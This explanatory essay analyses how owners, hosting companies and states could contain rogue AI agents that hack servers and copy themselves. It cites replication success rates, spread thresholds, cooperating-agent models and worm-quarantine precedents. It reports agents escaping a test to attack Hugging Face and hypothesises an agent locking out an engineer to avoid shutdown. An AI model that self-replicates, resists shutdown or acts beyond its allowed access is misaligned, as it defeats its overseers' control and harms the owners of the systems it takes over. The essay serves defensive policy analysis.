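Assuming a fixed chance of success makes the defenders' position look better than it is, because AI systems improve. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on the skills needed to copy themselves and found that they posed no credible threat yet but were improving rapidly. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the full process of breaking into a server, stealing its login details and setting up a working copy of an AI model there. Excluding runs in which a model refused, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded 6% of the time, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 16%, and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) 81%. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

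The Claude models installed copies of a smaller open-weight model because they had no access to their own weights. But another small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself in 33% of runs. In one demonstration, it went through four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

These targets were simple too. Each had one easily exploited flaw and no defenses, and the researchers told the model which server to attack. The target also needed a powerful graphics processor, which few servers on the internet have. The results are better evidence of how fast the skill is improving than of how a power company would fare.

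If the chance of success rises, owners have to remove the agent sooner. With 50 attempts a day, these are the limits for keeping each foothold below one new one:

| Chance of success | Average time until removal must be below |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 6.7 days |
| 1% | 2 days |
| 3% | 16 hours |
| 10% | 4.8 hours |
| 30% | 1.6 hours |

A well-staffed security team could meet the two-day limit. At 30%, only automatic containment would be fast enough at night and on weekends. In Air and colleagues' tests, making each copy took 30 to 60 minutes.

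Owners can also lower the agent's chance of success, and AI helps them find their own flaws. However intelligent the agent is, it can't use a connection that an owner has removed. Patching is a weaker defense because it is slow. Guan and colleagues also gave their worm public information about flaws that researchers had disclosed after its language model's training ended, and 41 of its 67 attempts on machines with those flaws succeeded. Separating networks helps protect an owner during the months that a patch can take, and practicing manual operation limits the damage if the agent still gets in.

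The chance of success can rise even if the AI model stays the same. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) considers agents that work together to take over more computers. If agents work alone, the condition for growth is much the same as the one above. Each attempt's chance of success must exceed the fraction of agents lost in each period divided by the number of agents that a success adds. If agents cooperate, larger groups succeed more often, so a small group may shrink while a large group of identical agents grows.

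In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, agents need a 20% chance of success to grow in number, and a group of 16 has only a 10% chance. Each doubling of the group reduces its chance of failure by about 2.4%, so a group needs about 463 agents to grow. They call this a toy theory and do not claim that current agents are near such a threshold. But they point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while it has published tests of teams of only up to 16 on cybersecurity tasks.

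With a threshold like this, defenders wouldn't have to find every copy, because reducing 600 agents to 300 would make the rest decline. They would have to act early, though, and the threshold disappears once a single agent is good enough to spread by itself.

### What if owners fail together?

Because many owners buy the same products, the spread model is wrong to treat every attempt as independent. Suppose one-fifth of owners use the same remote-access software, and the agent discovers a flaw in it that can be exploited half the time. The agent's chance of success against a random owner rises to at least 10%. If removal still takes five days, each foothold leads to 25 new ones.

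More owners wouldn't give defenders much more time either. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* shows that the time a well-designed worm needs to spread grows only with the logarithm of the number of machines. For Code Red and its 360,000 machines, that works out to about seven hours, and doubling the number of machines would add only 23 minutes.

The supplier can fix the flaw once for everybody, which is a strong reason to hold suppliers to security standards as well as owners. But each owner still has to install the fix. During the Code Red outbreak, it took 16 days to remove the flaw from most machines, according to *Internet Quarantine* by Moore, Shannon and colleagues.

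Moore and colleagues simulated networks that began filtering out a worm like Code Red two hours after it appeared. When the customer networks in 75% of the internet's sections installed filters, the worm could still infect more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines within a day. When only the 40 largest internet providers did so, it infected less than 5%, because most traffic passes through a few big providers. So a few companies that are neither the victims nor the state might stop a shared failure better than thousands of owners could.

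An agent that adapts would weaken this defense. The filters recognized Code Red by its content, but an agent that writes a new attack for each target may leave nothing constant to recognize. Providers would then have to block infected machines one by one. In the simulation's ideal case, where every machine took part, this worked only if they blocked each machine within 20 minutes of infection, while filtering by content gave them up to two hours.

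Defensive tools can also be a shared weakness. If a thousand waterworks bought the same non-agentic adviser and an attacker learned how to make it recommend a dangerous connection, their engineers would all receive the same bad advice, and some would probably follow it. Owners would be safer using several different tools and separating critical machinery in a way that doesn't depend on any of them.

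### What if the central authority fails?

If one authority is responsible for interdiction, everyone depends on it. It may lose staff, as CISA did in 2025, or misjudge an attack. An intruder who got into its systems might find tools for entering other people's computers. A government could also falsely declare an emergency to abuse the power to disconnect any machine.

In 2003, Moore and colleagues considered a central authority that would install security updates automatically across hundreds of thousands of organizations. They thought it would need more trust and coordination than existed. That is probably still true, and letting the state into everyone's machines to hunt agents would take even more trust.

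One authority can set the rules and approve operations while several bodies can carry them out. If the FBI is overwhelmed, a cloud company can still close an account. Owners can also contain intruders themselves if the central authority fails. The danger of abuse is harder to remove, though short time limits, review by a judge, and denying the authority standing access to owners' systems would help.

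### Does defense need AI agents?

The proposal keeps agents away from owners because a defensive agent could itself go rogue. Bengio and colleagues give three general reasons for this worry. However carefully people specify a goal, a capable AI system could satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose. A system may also learn a different goal from the one its developers intended, and behave well until its circumstances change. Finally, nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, since both help it succeed. For example, an agent that a power company has told to keep intruders out might lock out the engineer who tries to stop it.

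Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative, Scientist AI, which has two parts. One develops theories to explain the data it receives, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Training would reward good explanations, not effects on the world. People could ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist, to keep it from shaping events through its answers. They expect more computing power to bring the system closer to the single best answer, but cite evidence that it makes current systems more prone to deception.

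A power company could use such a system to rank its weak points or as a guardrail on a defensive agent. If the company accepts a 1% risk of serious harm from any single action, the agent could isolate a laptop immediately when the guardrail estimates the risk at 0.1%. If the agent then proposed to disconnect a substation's controls and the guardrail estimated the risk at 4%, an engineer would have to decide. This would remove much of the delay that human approval causes.

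But Scientist AI is a research plan, and nobody has shown that a system this capable would stay free of goals. A guardrail also restrains only agents whose operators have installed it. It might have stopped OpenAI's agents from leaving their test, but it wouldn't stop an agent running a downloaded model on a stolen computer, because that agent wouldn't submit its plans for checking. Owners would still have to keep it out by other means.

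The main argument for autonomous defense is speed. According to Just Security, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025 to automate 80% to 90% of an operation against about thirty targets. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) recommends that the European Union monitor such attacks in real time, invest in AI defenses and depend less on American models. Hugging Face's experience supports the last recommendation, since the American models it first tried refused to do much of the analysis of the attack.

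The need for speed justifies automation more than it justifies AI agents. Moore and colleagues concluded that a successful defense against worms would have to react automatically within minutes, but blocking a listed address or a known piece of code takes only a fixed rule. Agents handle surprises better than fixed rules do, but an owner can often respond crudely to a surprise on its own network, by disconnecting whatever is behaving strangely. A pursuer on other people's machines can't do that and has to work out what it is dealing with as it goes. So agents are probably needed most in interdiction, which the proposal gives to the state.

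The proposal would then move the danger to the state instead of avoiding it. This is already happening to some extent. Just Security cites June 2026 reports that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use its Mythos model for offensive cyber operations.

Moving the agents to one agency still has some value, because ten agents there are easier to supervise than thousands in power stations and waterworks. But each of the agency's agents would be more dangerous, since its job is to break into computers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* that autonomous cyber operations could accidentally lead to nuclear escalation. The state should therefore use agents only where simpler methods fail. Closing a cloud account or canceling stolen credentials, for example, takes a phone call and a fixed procedure.

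### Four ways to divide the work

Roberto Baldoni, the first head of Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, suggests a change to the division in a 2026 article for CEPA, a think tank. He observes that a company hosting an AI agent often has direct control over the machine, which governments lack. He therefore argues that governments should decide in advance when such a company may act without asking. Its measures would have to be narrow and reversible, such as revoking the agent's access, isolating it or suspending it. If these were not enough, public authorities would take the lead.

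Baldoni would also let defensive agents block connections and isolate systems almost instantly, within categories that governments had approved. Entering an adversary's network, or one in a third country, would still require a government's authorization. He is less strict about agents than the proposal, but he keeps the same limit on entering other people's machines.

The idea has a precedent. Schneier on Security's *Internet Quarantines* (2010) discusses a proposal by Microsoft's Scott Charney that internet providers disconnect infected computers, clean them and then reconnect them.

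The table compares Baldoni's arrangement with the strict division, the American program that deputizes companies, and a plan in which the state hardens the weakest owners' systems.

| Arrangement | Speed | Most likely error | Who is accountable? | Does it need AI agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict division | Minutes to days on owners' machines, often months elsewhere | Interdiction comes too late | Owners for their own systems, the state for the rest | Not for owners, perhaps for the state |
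| Powers agreed in advance for hosting companies | Minutes, once the company notices | Suspending an innocent customer | The company, under public rules | Rarely |
| Companies deputized by the state | As fast as officials can approve operations | Damaging the wrong machine | The official who approves and the company, with liability unsettled | Not necessarily, but the program allows them |
| The state hardens the weakest owners | Slow, but done before an attack | Breaking a system that officials don't understand | Shared, so each side may blame the other | Mainly for finding flaws |

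In the spread model, Baldoni's arrangement helps most against an agent on a rented machine, because the hosting company could stop it in minutes instead of leaving it for 60 days. But the company has to notice the agent first. OpenAI had full control of its own test runs in July 2026 and still took ten days to realize that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. A hosting company also loses money when it suspends a paying customer, while the agent's victims are usually other companies' customers. Public rules would therefore have to require companies to act in some cases, not just permit them to.

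False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, ten of which are unknowingly running a rogue agent. An automatic rule catches all ten but also wrongly flags one customer in 10,000. The company would then suspend about 100 innocent customers along with the ten. This might be acceptable if the suspension lasted an hour and only blocked outgoing connections to new addresses, but not if one of the 100 was a hospital and the company shut down its whole account. The arrangement's safety would depend on the exact thresholds, which Baldoni leaves open. He also wants governments to have enough technical staff to check the companies' judgments, because otherwise public authority "exists only on paper".

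Deputized companies can reach machines whose hosts refuse to help, including some abroad. But officials must approve each operation, and an agent that nobody sent might not count as a permitted target. This arrangement seems better suited to pursuing a criminal gang for weeks than to stopping an outbreak in its first hours.

Many of the weakest owners will not pay for enough protection themselves, and helping them could have a surprisingly large effect. Suppose an agent picks targets at random, and each attempt has a 9.1% chance of success against the weakest tenth of owners and a 0.1% chance against the others. The average chance is 1%, so if the agent makes 50 attempts a day from each foothold and defenders remove each foothold after five days, each one leads to an average of 2.5 new ones. If the strong owners became perfectly secure, that number would fall only to about 2.3. If the state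 reduced the chance of success against the weakest tenth to 1%, still ten times the chance against the others, the number would fall below 0.5 and the agent would die out.

The state could do this with grants, a shared service that installs updates, or engineers who visit small utilities. The owner's staff would have to take part, since they know which machines must not stop. This work is slow and would not shut down a rented machine, so it complements powers for hosting companies. Neither would stop an agent on a computer abroad whose host ignores every request. The victim's government would still need the other country's help or some way to enter the machine.
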